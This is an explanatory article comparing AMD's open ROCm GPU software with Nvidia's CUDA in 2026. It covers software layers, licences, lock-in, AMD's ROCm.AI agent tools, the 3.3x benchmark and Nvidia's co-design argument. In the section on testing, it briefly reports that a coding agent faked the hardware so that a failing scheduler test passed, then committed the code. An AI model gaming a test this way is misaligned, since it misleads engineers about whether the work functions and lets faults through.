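# AMD's open ROCm software as a challenge to Nvidia's CUDA in 2026

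## What CUDA and ROCm are, and why an AI buyer depends on them

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for running programs on its graphics processing units (GPUs), and ROCm is AMD's counterpart for its own GPUs. CUDA is mostly proprietary, while ROCm is mostly open source. GPUs began as chips for drawing images, but they are good at doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is most of the work in running an AI model. Both platforms include drivers, a compiler, libraries of ready-made routines and tools for finding errors.

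Anyone who buys or rents GPUs depends on software such as CUDA or ROCm as much as on the chip itself. A model runs on a chip only if each of its operations has a working program for that chip, and it runs fast only if someone has tuned those programs. Two chips with the same rated peak speed can therefore differ widely in how much work they do per dollar.

CUDA has a ten-year lead over ROCm. *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* (Peddie, 2026) dates CUDA's announcement to November 2006. Six years later, three researchers in Toronto used it to train AlexNet on two Nvidia chips. AlexNet was an image-recognition system that did much to move the field to GPUs. Nvidia now counts more than 11 million CUDA developers and over 1,000 libraries. In July 2026, in its latest attempt to win some of Nvidia's business, AMD launched the MI455X, a GPU for the largest AI models, and Helios, a rack that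 joins 72 of them. Whether buyers can use these machines in place of Nvidia's depends largely on ROCm.

### Inference and training

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training means adjusting the weights to improve the model, and inference means running the finished model.

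Inference has two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once. For each token, every attention layer, which relates tokens to one another, computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, used in processing all later tokens. The software stores them in the GPU's memory as the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and at every step the GPU reads the weights and the conversation's whole cache.

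The cache can grow very large. Its size in bytes per token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where the 2 counts the key and the value. A model with 80 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, uses about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

Prefill and decode have different bottlenecks. During prefill, the GPU applies each weight it reads to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. During decode, it applies each weight to only one new token per conversation, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. Serving software eases this limit by batching many conversations so that they share each read of the weights, but the GPU must still read a separate KV cache for each conversation. Some operators also run prefill and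 decode on separate machines and send the KV cache from one to the other, which is called disaggregated inference.

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to just a few of them. As AMD explains in its white paper on the MI455X, such a model has more parameters than a conventional one but uses only a fraction of them for any token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because every expert has to stay loaded. If the experts are on different GPUs, the software has to send tokens to them and bring the results back at each of these layers.

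A collective is an exchange of data among a whole group of GPUs. Sending tokens to experts is an "all-to-all", in which every GPU sends data to every other. In an "all-reduce", the GPUs add up numbers that each has computed separately, and all of them receive the total. Training relies heavily on all-reduces. The GPUs run example text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and work backwards to find how each weight should change. Because different GPUs handle different examples, they have to combine their results before updating the weights. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. One slow or faulty GPU can hold up all the others, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which it can restart.

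### One request, from the serving engine to the chip

When someone types a question into a chatbot whose operator runs an openly available model on its own GPUs, the question first goes to a serving engine, typically vLLM or SGLang, which are both open source. The engine turns the text into tokens, selects waiting requests for the next batch and reserves memory for their KV caches.

The engine then runs the model, which is usually written in PyTorch, the leading framework for building neural networks. The model's instructions are still general, such as multiplying two matrices or normalising a result, and PyTorch passes each one to the code for the GPU in the machine. Little of the software used up to this point belongs to either vendor, though both contribute to these shared projects. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026) names PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang among those to which it contributes.

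Below PyTorch, Nvidia's and AMD's chips use different libraries. Matrix multiplication, which is most of the work, is handled by cuBLAS on Nvidia's chips and by rocBLAS or hipBLASLt on AMD's. For other standard neural-network operations, Nvidia has cuDNN and AMD has MIOpen. The component list in AMD's *What is ROCm?* (2026) can confuse newcomers because many libraries come in pairs. Names beginning with "roc" generally mark AMD's own implementation, while many beginning with "hip" mark a thin layer that can pass the same call to either company's library. For example, hipBLAS works on top of rocBLAS or cuBLAS.

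A library launches kernels, small programs that run on the GPU and each carry out one operation. A kernel runs as thousands of threads, which the chip executes in groups of fixed size. Nvidia's groups, called "warps", have 32 threads. AMD's, called "wavefronts", have 64 on its earlier Instinct data-center GPUs and 32 on the MI455X. Tuning a kernel means fitting its use of threads and on-chip memory to one particular chip design. The general libraries rarely cover the newest kinds of attention or expert routing, so serving engines include specialised kernels. For Nvidia's chips, many of these come from FlashInfer, a library of inference kernels, or from CUTLASS, a set of templates for building new ones. AMD's nearest equivalents are AITER and Composable Kernel.

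A compiler has to turn each kernel into machine code, mostly before the request arrives. For Nvidia chips, programmers write in CUDA's version of C++, which the compiler nvcc translates into an intermediate language, PTX, and then into machine code. For AMD chips, they write in HIP, a C++ interface so close to CUDA that a tool named HIPIFY can translate much CUDA code automatically. AMD's compiler driver, HIPCC, passes HIP code to LLVM, a compiler project that much of the industry shares. The resulting machine code is built for one family of chips, which AMD's tools identify by a code, such as gfx950 for the MI355X of 2025 or gfx1250 for the MI455X.

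Finally, a runtime library reserves memory and places the compiled kernel in a queue, and a driver in the operating system gives the program access to the chip. If the model spans several GPUs, a collective library (NCCL at Nvidia, RCCL at AMD) moves data among them between kernel runs. The new token returns to the engine, and the process repeats for the next one.

| Layer | CUDA side | ROCm side |
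|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang (open) | the same |
| Framework | PyTorch (open) | the same |
| Standard libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN (closed) | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt, MIOpen (MIT licence) |
| Templates for new kernels | CUTLASS (open) | Composable Kernel (MIT) |
| Collective library | NCCL (open) | RCCL (custom licence) |
| Language and compiler | CUDA C++, nvcc (closed) | HIP, HIPCC (MIT); LLVM (Apache) |
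| Runtime and driver library | CUDA runtime, libcuda (closed) | HIP (MIT); ROCR (NCSA) |
| Driver in the operating system | Linux kernel modules (open) | Linux kernel driver (GPL 2.0) |

### Which parts are open

Nvidia says that CUDA, cuDNN and TensorRT, its optimiser for inference, "are not open source". Its *End User License Agreement* (2025) for the toolkit permits developers to write applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". It forbids them to reverse-engineer the toolkit, or to take apart the compiled programs it produces in order to translate them for another make of chip. Developers keep all rights in the applications they write. On a plain reading, a company may rewrite its own source code for AMD chips, but it may not use cuBLAS there or translate the compiled program instead of rewriting the source.

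*Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) describes replacing Nvidia's compiler, driver library and mathematics libraries on one small machine, a DGX Spark. Nvidia does not document its GPUs' machine code, so Stapleton, directing AI coding agents, had to work it out, partly by compiling small test kernels and studying the output. By 21 October 2026 the new software was serving a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model without any CUDA libraries. It still relied on Nvidia's open kernel module and on the GPU's firmware, which nobody else can replace because the chip checks its signature. The project targets an Nvidia chip, so it offers no route to AMD, but it shows that a single engineer using AI agents can now replace Nvidia's closed compiler and libraries.

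AMD's *ROCm licenses* lists the licence for each ROCm component. Most use the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code, even inside a closed product. The Apache and NCSA licences, which cover the compiler and the low-level runtime, are similarly permissive. The Linux driver is under version 2.0 of the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish their changes. AMD supplies a decoder for profiling traces and a set of compiler optimisations for CPUs only in binary form, and its GPU firmware is also closed, but customers can still read the code for matrix multiplication.

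ROCm is more open than CUDA, but Nvidia has also published the source of several important pieces, including NCCL, CUTLASS, its Linux kernel modules, the inference library TensorRT-LLM, and Dynamo, which spreads inference over many machines. Much of this code still needs Nvidia's closed compiler and driver library. A customer who finds a fault in AMD's rocBLAS can repair it, but has to wait for Nvidia to fix one in cuBLAS. The freedom to make repairs is very useful to a company with its own kernel engineers, while a company without them benefits only from the repairs that other people make.

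### Three sources of lock-in

Lock-in here means the cost of switching to another chip that would otherwise be the better buy. CUDA's lock-in has three sources, and each needs a different remedy.

One way an AI buyer depends on CUDA is through code that the buyer, or a supplier it relies on, has written for it. Peddie warns that CUDA raises switching costs for any team that writes to it directly, and recommends that technology chiefs identify which of their code paths do this. A company that only runs a popular model in vLLM may have no CUDA code of its own, while a trading firm or a research laboratory may have years of it.

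Another is the store of libraries and kernels that Nvidia and its users have tuned over nearly two decades. A software company that calls one of Nvidia's libraries gets, in Peddie's words, "tuning that Nvidia maintains". If the company leaves Nvidia, it has to find or build a substitute that is both correct and as fast. Slow code costs money, because an operator whose model runs at half the speed a chip allows needs twice as many chips. Translating the source code doesn't solve this, since a kernel that suits one chip design may run poorly on another.

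The last source is people and the tests they have built. It is easier to hire a programmer who knows CUDA than one who knows HIP. Nvidia's 11 million is the company's own count and probably includes many who never write a kernel, but nobody disputes that more programmers know CUDA. Large software projects also use gating tests, which a proposed change has to pass before it can enter the main version. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, regard these as the tests that truly count, because they keep faults out. If a shared project runs its gating tests only on Nvidia's GPUs, a change can break the software on AMD's without anybody noticing until a customer does. Together, such small failures give a platform a reputation for unreliability, which keeps users away and leaves fewer people to find the next fault.

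### ROCm from 2016 to 2025

Before ROCm, AMD had tried twice to open its GPUs to general computing, with platforms named Close to Metal and Stream. In late 2015 it announced the Boltzmann Initiative, a plan for new compilers and tools that included a way to port CUDA code to AMD GPUs. ROCm grew out of that plan. AMD released version 1.0 in 2016 and had reached version 1.3 by November. The name originally stood for Radeon Open Compute, after AMD's Radeon graphics cards.

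ROCm's early successes came in scientific computing. Frontier and El Capitan, two American supercomputers that can each perform more than a billion billion calculations a second, run on AMD chips and ROCm. But national laboratories are unusual customers, because their programmers know their code intimately and can spend months working around a fault. AI companies want to run a new model the week it comes out, and ROCm served them badly. Shan and colleagues report that Microsoft bought AMD's MI300X in 2023 and then skipped the next two generations because of unreliable memory chips and poor software.

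The harshest verdict of that period came from SemiAnalysis, whose first article on AMD's software called it broken and gave AMD a "0% chance" of closing the gap with Nvidia in AI chips. For many months its analysts reported ROCm bugs more often than anyone else, and dozens of AMD engineers sorted through their reports. This was only one firm's experience, but it came from daily use. ROCm was open source throughout, which suggests that publishing code is not enough to make it good. In 2025 the programmer George Hotz, whom Shan and colleagues quote, attributed the problem to AMD's leaders, who he said "just didn't see the value in investing in software until recently".

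The 0% verdict is out of date. By April 2025 SemiAnalysis was describing AMD as "on the right track", and it later wrote that the software had "massively improved" since January 2025. ROCm was at version 6.4.1 in June 2025, when EESSI's *Overview of ROCm Ecosystem* (2025) catalogued the stack for European scientific users. Version 7 followed the same year, and the current edition of AMD's *What is ROCm?* covers version 10.2.0.

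### The MI455X and Helios

The hardware ROCm now has to support differs from its predecessors mainly in how many GPUs work as one. AMD's earlier systems, up to the MI355X, put eight GPUs in a server and wired each directly to the other seven. The Helios rack has 72 MI455X GPUs, in 18 trays of four (AMD, 2026). Every GPU connects to each of 12 switches, so data can pass between any two GPUs in the rack through a single switch. Helios is the first AMD system to link its GPUs this way.

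An MI355X has seven direct links of 153 gigabytes per second, one to each neighbour, so when it needs to send a lot of data to one neighbour, the other six links don't help. An MI455X connects through switches and has 3.6 terabytes per second in total, counting both directions. AMD designed the network so that all of this bandwidth can go to a single route when the work requires it. The chip also splits large transfers across its links automatically, which AMD says means that communication libraries don't need to account for the network's layout. This should considerably help mixture-of-experts models, which constantly send data between experts. However, a collective library now has to perform well across 72 GPUs instead of eight.

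Each MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory, which gives the rack about 31 terabytes. A model with a trillion four-bit weights needs 500 gigabytes before any KV cache, which is slightly more than one chip can hold but a small part of the rack's memory.

Sources differ on the memory bandwidth of each GPU in AMD's Helios rack. AMD advertised 19.6 terabytes per second at its 2025 event but now specifies 23.3. Some later accounts still use the older figure, and NAND Research's *AMD Launches Helios Rack-Scale Platform, MI400 Series and Strong Partnerships* (2026) gives "nearly 20 TB/s" per GPU and 1.4 petabytes per second for the 72-GPU rack, for which AMD now quotes 1.7. The difference affects decode directly. If weights and caches fill the memory, reading all of it once takes about 22 milliseconds at the old rate and 18.5 at the new one, and any decode step that needs the full contents takes at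 least that long.

These are peak figures, and reaching them depends on software. By AMD's specification, the MI455X can perform about 40 million billion operations a second on four-bit numbers. To keep its arithmetic units busy at that rate, given its bandwidth, the chip must apply each weight it reads to roughly 430 tokens, but a single conversation in decode supplies only one. Approaching the peak therefore requires engines that batch well, kernels that waste little and collectives that finish on time. AMD cannot simply reuse its existing kernels, because the MI455X has a new instruction set.

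## AMD's case: open code and coding agents make CUDA easier to leave

AMD argues that open software improves faster than closed software because more people can work on it, and that coding agents have made this advantage much larger. These AI systems, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, can do work that used to need scarce GPU programmers. AMD expects them to do it best on code they can read.

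In Computer Weekly's *AMD pushes for open ecosystem to challenge Cuda dominance*, Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice-president of AI software, says the company could build a closed platform, "but we won't get the velocity of an open ecosystem".

Suppose a model runs slowly on an MI355X because one matrix multiplication has an unusual shape. With ROCm, the operator's engineers can open hipBLASLt, see which kernel it selected and write a better one. On an Nvidia chip they could write a replacement with CUTLASS, but they couldn't see why cuBLAS had selected a slow kernel. *ROCm 10.0*, AMD's account of its August 2026 release, describes a tool for this problem. It times the available kernels on the customer's own machines and saves a profile of the fastest, so the customer doesn't have to share weights or data with AMD.

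A fix is more useful once it goes upstream, into the main version of a shared project such as vLLM. Every AMD user then receives it with the next release, and its author no longer has to reapply it to each new version. Shan and colleagues report that in early 2026, fixes to AITER and vLLM made Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, up to 18 times as responsive on AMD's chips in under 30 days. The fixes went into vLLM 0.18. The size of the gain also shows that the model ran badly on those chips at first.

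By June 2026 Elangovan was making a bolder claim about agents, arguing in *All software is an optimization of tokens and time* that because ROCm's code is public, it is "natively built into frontier models", which have therefore learned about AMD's hardware and software. AMD's agents use that knowledge to rewrite ROCm. The new code can then become training material for later models, a loop that Zigler calls a flywheel in *AMD is using agentic AI to rewrite ROCm and accelerate software delivery*. Elangovan also expects outsiders to add what they need, such as a new profiler or a Python-based language for kernels.

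Shan and colleagues agree that AMD's open compiler and mostly open kernels give it an advantage in this way of working. Anthropic, which plans to deploy up to two gigawatts of MI455X chips, will also use its Claude models to help develop ROCm, according to AMD (2026).

AMD makes a simpler offer to companies with their own CUDA code, which an analyst at the July event summed up to SiliconANGLE (2026) as using AI to rewrite CUDA programs for ROCm. After HIPIFY translates the code, an agent can run the program, read the errors and retune the slow kernels for AMD's chip. If that works reliably, old CUDA code is much less of a reason to stay with Nvidia, and the shortage of HIP programmers matters less.

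### How AMD builds and ships ROCm

Published source code is of limited use to people who can't build and test it. TheRock, AMD's new build and release system, compiles, packages and tests the whole ROCm stack in one automated pipeline, from the low-level libraries to ready-made PyTorch packages. AMD tried it in preview versions 7.9 to 7.13, alongside production versions 7.0 to 7.2, and moved it into production with 7.14 in July 2026. According to AMD's *ROCm 7.14*, developers now work in public repositories, propose changes publicly and use test pipelines that outsiders can inspect. This also suits coding agents, which improve their work by trying changes and reading the results.

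The same source tree serves Instinct data-center GPUs, Radeon graphics cards and the graphics built into Ryzen processors, on both Linux and Windows. AMD wants developers to start on a laptop and move their work to a data center, as people have long done with CUDA on Nvidia's gaming cards. But not every component runs on every chip. For example, AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 7.13.0 release notes* (2026) list hipSPARSELt, a library for matrices with many zeros, as supporting only Instinct GPUs. A kernel tuned for a laptop will also usually need retuning for an MI355X.

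AMD aims to release a new version of ROCm about every six weeks, and it has kept to that so far. AMD's *Release notes* for its programming guide date version 7.14.0 to 15 July 2026. ROCm 10.0 followed in August (AMD skipped two numbers to mark the platform's tenth year), and AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026) are dated 5 October. The average gap between these three releases was 41 days.

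Frequent releases bring fixes sooner but give customers more upgrades to test. AMD's *Transition guide from legacy ROCm release stream* lists new installation directories and package names, so customers upgrading from ROCm 7.2 or earlier may also have to fix their installation scripts.

Customers who would rather not assemble the software themselves can use AMD's containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The ROCm 10.0 containers include vLLM and go through the same tests as the rest of the release. AMD says Instinct customers will see fewer differences between the system they evaluate and the one they put into production.

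AMD also tries to support important new models on the day they come out. Shan and colleagues report that AMD took many months to approach Nvidia's performance on DeepSeek R1 in disaggregated inference, but had a competitive setup for MiniMax M3 on the model's first day. They add that their own staff often fix bugs to get such first-day tests running, and that AMD's configurations currently need such fixes more often.

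### ROCm.AI, part by part

ROCm.AI is a set of tools for using ROCm through coding agents. AMD announced it in July 2026 and released it with ROCm 10.0. ITPro's *AMD expands its software stack with Rocm.ai* reports that Vamsi Boppana, AMD's senior vice-president of AI, said at the launch that the tools would turn popular agents into "Rocm superusers".

**The ROCm CLI**, or command-line interface, replaces a collection of scripts with one program. `rocm serve` followed by a model's name starts that model, and `rocm examine` checks the drivers and settings for faults. People, automated tests and, with permission, agents can run these commands. The program can keep several versions of ROCm side by side and return to an earlier one after a bad upgrade. A companion display, the ROCm Console, shows live memory use, power and tokens per watt. AMD warns that the interface will keep changing, and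 it has already renamed the diagnostic command, which was `rocm doctor` in AMD's *ROCm.AI* (2026), published in July.

**AMD Skills** are packages of instructions from AMD that Claude, Codex and Cursor can load when a task needs them. If a developer asks an agent to run a language model on an MI355X, the agent can follow AMD's tested steps for setting up vLLM. Another skill turns a profiler's trace into a performance report. Skills make up for a weakness in Elangovan's argument. A model's training data covers only the ROCm that was public when the data ended, and AMD puts out a new release every six weeks, so what the model learned soon goes out of date.

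**Hyperloom** is the most ambitious part. It tries to make a particular model run faster on a particular machine, which AMD says can take specialists weeks and takes Hyperloom hours. The user names the model and its settings, and a group of agents then repeats the loop that AMD's *Hyperloom* sets out:

1. Profile. Magpie, a benchmarking tool, runs the workload and records a trace of what the GPU did and when.
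2. Analyze. TraceLens finds the slow kernels in the trace. It estimates how fast each could run, given the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, and ranks the possible improvements.
3. Plan. An orchestrating program scores each possible change by its expected gain and estimated cost.
4. Optimize. Two systems of agents work in parallel. GEAK rewrites individual kernels, while Arbor looks for improvements across the whole workload.
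5. Validate. Hyperloom checks that the results are still correct and measures the speed again before it accepts a change.

The loop ends when the work is complete or the time runs out, and the user gets a report of the changes and their measured or expected gains. A human engineer usually tries the most promising ideas and stops when the gains shrink, but Hyperloom can go on to try ideas that are less likely to work, including fixes that require changes to several projects' code. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes how the kernel-writing agents find a project's existing tests and handle kernels spread over several files. The agents work in HIP, FlyDSL and Triton. Triton is OpenAI's open-source kernel language and can target both AMD and Nvidia GPUs.

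Boppana said one developer had put 14,000 models through Hyperloom. The system therefore seems to need little human attention, but the number doesn't show how much faster the models became. AMD cautions that gains vary with the workload and the starting point. Hyperloom has the permissive MIT licence, according to AMD's *Hyperloom documentation* (2026), but AMD instructs users to run it through Cursor, Claude Code or Codex, which are other companies' commercial products.

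In August AMD described ROCm.AI as "generally available", but its parts were at different stages:

| Part of ROCm 10.0 | Status in August 2026 | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Core SDK, built with TheRock | Production | Windows users unpack an archive; installers due later in 2026 |
| vLLM containers | Production | For other engines, users need separate packages |
| ROCm Optiq 1.0, a viewer for profiling data | Generally available | Displays data from AMD's profilers |
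| AMD Skills | Available in the Claude Code, Codex and Cursor marketplaces | The catalogue was still a preview in July |
| Hyperloom | Public | First package numbered 1.0.0a1, an alpha; supports the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X |
| ROCm CLI and Console | Technology preview | Official support for ROCm 10 "coming soon" |

The MI455X is missing from Hyperloom's list, so at launch buyers of AMD's newest chip could not count on the company's most advanced tuning tool.

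### What the 3.3x figure measures

AMD says ROCm.AI makes inference 3.3 times as fast, on average, as ROCm 7 on the same hardware. According to the test design AMD published with the July announcement, its engineers measured tokens per second for three openly available models on a server with eight MI355X GPUs. They compared ROCm 7.0 with ROCm 7.2.2 plus extra optimisations, a combination AMD calls a preview of ROCm.AI. The test did not include ROCm 10.

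The serving engines changed as well:

| Model | Older engine | Newer engine |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | SGLang 0.5.8 | ATOM 0.1.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | vLLM 0.16.0 | vLLM 0.22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SGLang 0.5.2 | SGLang 0.5.13 |

(For DeepSeek-R1, AMD's notes give version 0.5.13 on both sides, but the older container's name includes 0.5.2 and a date in September 2025.)

The test fairly measures how much AMD's whole serving stack improved in less than a year. It can't separate the work of agents from that of human engineers, or the effect of AMD's libraries from that of six versions of improvements to vLLM. AMD gives only the average for the three models and omits the prompt lengths and the number of simultaneous users. A customer who already runs a recent engine probably has much of the gain already, so ROCm 10 is unlikely to triple its output. AMD's corresponding claim of 2.4x for training is harder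 to interpret because the company lists detailed software versions for only one of the two setups.

### Where ROCm is less open

AMD gives its closed firmware to server makers as finished images, which they pass on to customers. Customers therefore depend on both AMD and the server maker for a fix. AMD has opened more of the stack elsewhere, and in May 2026 it released the source code of its profiling trace decoder, previously a closed binary, with ROCm 7.13.

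AMD's case for openness is harder to make for new chips. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's AITER library contained a compiled matrix-multiplication kernel for the MI455X. The kernel handles NVFP4, an Nvidia number format that is fast becoming the default for models compressed to four bits. Customers can run a compiled kernel, but engineers and coding agents can't read and change it as easily as source code. If AMD ships other MI455X kernels this way, its case will be weakest for customers with the most tuning to do.

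Much of the hardest development also stays inside AMD. Shan and colleagues report that teams based mostly in Shanghai develop MoRI, AMD's communication software for distributed inference, and AMD's system for moving KV caches out of GPU memory. Outsiders may be able to read such code, but few have enough AMD GPUs to test changes to it, and AMD's own engineers complain of a shortage.

Coding agents make good tests more important. AMD wrote Spur, a job scheduler, in about a week as an alternative to Slurm, which supercomputer centres have used for some 20 years. Elangovan says that when one of Spur's tests kept failing, an agent simulated the hardware so that the test would pass, and then committed the code. Elangovan now thinks that 99.9% of a developer's time should go into writing and validating tests. Tests of GPU software need time on real GPUs, so making code easier to write doesn't by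 itself make ROCm improve faster.

His claim that models know ROCm natively also seems somewhat overstated. Models learn from examples of use as well as from source code, and CUDA's much larger community has probably published far more examples. Closed code doesn't stop agents from working on CUDA either, as Stapleton showed by replacing Nvidia's compiler and libraries on one machine. Readable source still gives ROCm a real advantage, because it leaves agents much less to work out for themselves.

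### Whether openness helps rivals as much

Improvements to shared software do help Nvidia. If AMD's engineers make vLLM better at choosing which requests to batch, Nvidia's customers can also benefit. But a faster kernel for AMD's MI355X helps only AMD's customers. AMD gives Nvidia little help by publishing the lower layers of ROCm, because most of that code is specific to AMD's chips.

AMD also benefits from the code Nvidia publishes. In ROCm 10.0, AMD updated the Nvidia NCCL code inside its own collective communication library, RCCL, from version 2.28.3 to 2.30.4. AMD calls communication libraries the largest investment in the release and says it wants to close the remaining gaps with Nvidia's. Merging Nvidia's code saves AMD a lot of work, but AMD has to wait for Nvidia to publish it and then adapt it to its own hardware.

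Both companies can use coding agents, and Nvidia can let its agents read cuBLAS's source code, which nobody else can read. This seems to me the weakest point in AMD's case, because closed code handicaps Nvidia's customers and rivals much more than Nvidia itself.

Coding agents that can move a program from CUDA to ROCm can presumably also move it back, or to a third company's chips. AMD has far more customers to gain than to lose from this, so it can welcome easier switching. But it would then have to win each new order on price, speed and supply, because it would have little lock-in of its own.

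### ATOM and the upstream engines

AMD also develops its own serving engine, ATOM, alongside its work on vLLM and SGLang. ATOM builds on an earlier plug-in for vLLM and now runs on its own. In *Unlocking Extreme AMD Instinct Inference with Software-Hardware Co-Optimization*, AMD contrasts its "ROCm-first priorities" with those of a general framework adapted to ROCm. A companion program, ATOMesh, handles inference across several machines. It routes requests and manages the transfer of KV caches between the prefill and decode machines. Shan and colleagues report that AMD derived it from SGLang's gateway and substantially reworked it.

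AMD can move quickly with a separate engine because its engineers can add a new kind of attention without first persuading vLLM's maintainers or checking that the change doesn't slow down other companies' chips. AMD used ATOM and ATOMesh for MiniMax-M3, and says it was "leading rather than following" on this model from the start.

AMD risks putting its best work into software that few customers use. An operator that has built its monitoring and request handling around vLLM would have to adapt and retest them for ATOM. It would also give up some freedom to run one engine on both AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs, which is a large part of the appeal of open software. Shan and colleagues want the standard open-source engines to get faster on AMD's chips, "not just AMD-only demos".

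The two efforts overlap. ATOM relies on AITER's kernels, which vLLM can also use, so a faster AITER kernel can reach customers who never install ATOM. Shan and colleagues say that ATOMesh plugs into both vLLM and SGLang. Improvements to ATOM's own scheduling or memory management don't carry over unless somebody rewrites them for the other engines. Nvidia similarly divides its work between TensorRT-LLM and upstream projects, but the duplication is less of a problem for it because upstream developers already tend to build and test for its chips first.

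AMD got the GLM-5 result in its 3.3x average by moving the model from SGLang to ATOM, so a customer who stays with SGLang may not see the same gain. Buyers should ask AMD for results on the engine they plan to use, and ask how long ATOM's improvements usually take to reach that engine.

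## Nvidia's case: the advantage lies in the whole system, not in CUDA code alone

AMD treats CUDA mainly as code, which agents can now help customers rewrite. Nvidia argues that it sells complete systems whose chips, networks and software it designs together, with libraries for many fields besides language models. If Nvidia is right, even a perfect translation of a CUDA program into HIP removes only part of a customer's reason to stay with Nvidia.

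### The installed base and the libraries

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument at the company's GTC conference on 16 March 2026, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). He calls the installed base "the single hardest thing to achieve" and puts it at hundreds of millions of GPUs and computing systems. Developers write for CUDA because so many machines run it. Some of their new methods create new markets, and companies in those markets buy more Nvidia GPUs, which attracts more developers.

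A large installed base also spreads the cost of tuning. Huang said Nvidia keeps improving the software for its older GPUs because one optimisation can benefit millions of them. AMD has to recover similar engineering costs from far fewer chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites a projection that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the AI accelerator market through the decade.

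Long support makes a GPU cheaper to own, because the buyer can spread its price over more years. Huang said that cloud rental prices for Nvidia's Ampere chips were rising some six years after they first shipped. He also said that GPUs were almost impossible to find, so the rise may owe more to the shortage than to CUDA. Nvidia's *CUDA 13.2 Introduces Enhanced CUDA Tile Support and New Python Features* provides better evidence of long support, because it describes a release that extends the company's newest programming model to Ampere.

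Nvidia's roughly one thousand libraries cover fields such as genomics, chip manufacturing and the processing of large tables. Huang's example was Nestlé, which combines supply records from 185 countries in one database. With IBM's database software running on Nvidia's table library, cuDF, Nestlé did this five times as fast and at 83% lower cost. The comparison is with ordinary processors, so it doesn't show that AMD's GPUs would do worse. But to win this customer, AMD would need an equally good library and would have to persuade IBM to support it. Agents can speed up building the library much more than persuading IBM.

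Nvidia's developer numbers are less reliable. Its *20 Years of CUDA*, published for the same conference, gives 6 million, while Peddie reports 11 million for the same year. Nvidia probably changed what it counts.

### Chips, switches and software designed together

Huang credits much of Nvidia's recent progress to "extreme co-design", which means planning the chip, network and software as one machine. His main example was the move from Hopper GPUs, linked in groups of eight, to Grace Blackwell racks of 72. Nvidia promised 35 times as many tokens per watt and, by Huang's account, SemiAnalysis put the gain at 50 times. He thought better transistors alone would have given about 1.5 times. Later software updates raised average speeds on the same system from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000. As with AMD's 3.3x gain, the earlier software had left that much speed unused.

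AMD has no switch of its own for linking GPUs within a rack, so its Helios rack uses Broadcom's. Shan and colleagues report that Helios uses 432 of each switch's 512 lanes because the switch wasn't built for 72 GPUs. Nvidia designed its switch for a 72-GPU rack and wastes none of its bandwidth. Nvidia also removed the internal cables from its Rubin systems, which Huang said cut installation from two days to two hours.

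Co-design hasn't kept Nvidia ahead on every specification. In *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*, Burke (2026) considers this the first generation in which AMD has matched Nvidia's flagship rack on paper. According to *AMD unveils AI GPU to challenge Nvidia's Rubin* (Patrizio, 2026), the MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory to Rubin's 288, and slightly more bandwidth. AMD claims 15% more four-bit computing power per rack than Nvidia, yet Nvidia advertises up to 3,600 petaflops (million billion operations a second) for its rack, and AMD only 2,900. The companies evidently measure peak speed under different conditions.

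Huang claimed that a chip with the wrong architecture is not cheap enough "even if it's free". He put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $40 billion over 15 years, before any computers are installed. The site's power supply is fixed, so an owner who fills it with inefficient chips gets less computing for the same $40 billion.

Suppose the site costs S a year and Nvidia's equipment costs C a year. Ignoring electricity, free chips produce cheaper tokens if their output per watt is more than S ÷ (S + C) of Nvidia's. Based on Huang's figure, S is about $2.7 billion. If Nvidia's equipment cost $30 billion and lasted five years, C would be $6 billion and the threshold would be 31%. Free chips with half of Nvidia's efficiency would therefore still produce cheaper tokens, but the operator would earn only half the revenue. That matters greatly to an operator that can sell every token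 and can't get more power.

The example is plausible. Shan and colleagues calculate that AMD's share-based rebates could return about 105% of the purchase price to OpenAI and Meta if both buy enough and AMD's shares reach $600. With rebates that high, Nvidia would need a very large lead in efficiency to win on cost.

### Why Blackwell kernels still run on Rubin

Nvidia gives each GPU design a version number, called its compute capability. Data-center Blackwell chips start at 10.0, and Rubin is 10.7. Developers can build a kernel with "family-specific" features, which Nvidia guarantees will also work on later GPUs with the same major number (here 10), so a Blackwell kernel built this way should run on Rubin unchanged. For wider compatibility, Nvidia advises developers to include a copy of the program in PTX, its intermediate language, which the driver can compile for chips released later.

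Shan and colleagues confirm that Blackwell and Rubin have very similar instruction sets, whereas AMD changed its own for the MI455X. An attention kernel that an engineer spent months tuning for Blackwell will therefore work on Rubin from the first day, and will probably be fairly fast. It will still need adjusting for Rubin's memory speed, and it won't use new features such as a mode for weights compressed to three bits.

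Nvidia doesn't always provide this continuity. Some of Hopper's most advanced features work only in code built specifically for Hopper, and *SM Architecture Map*, an outside analysis of Nvidia's compiler tools, notes that such code will not run on Blackwell. Customers moving to Blackwell had to replace many of their best kernels, and they may have to do so again with Feynman, the generation Nvidia plans after Rubin.

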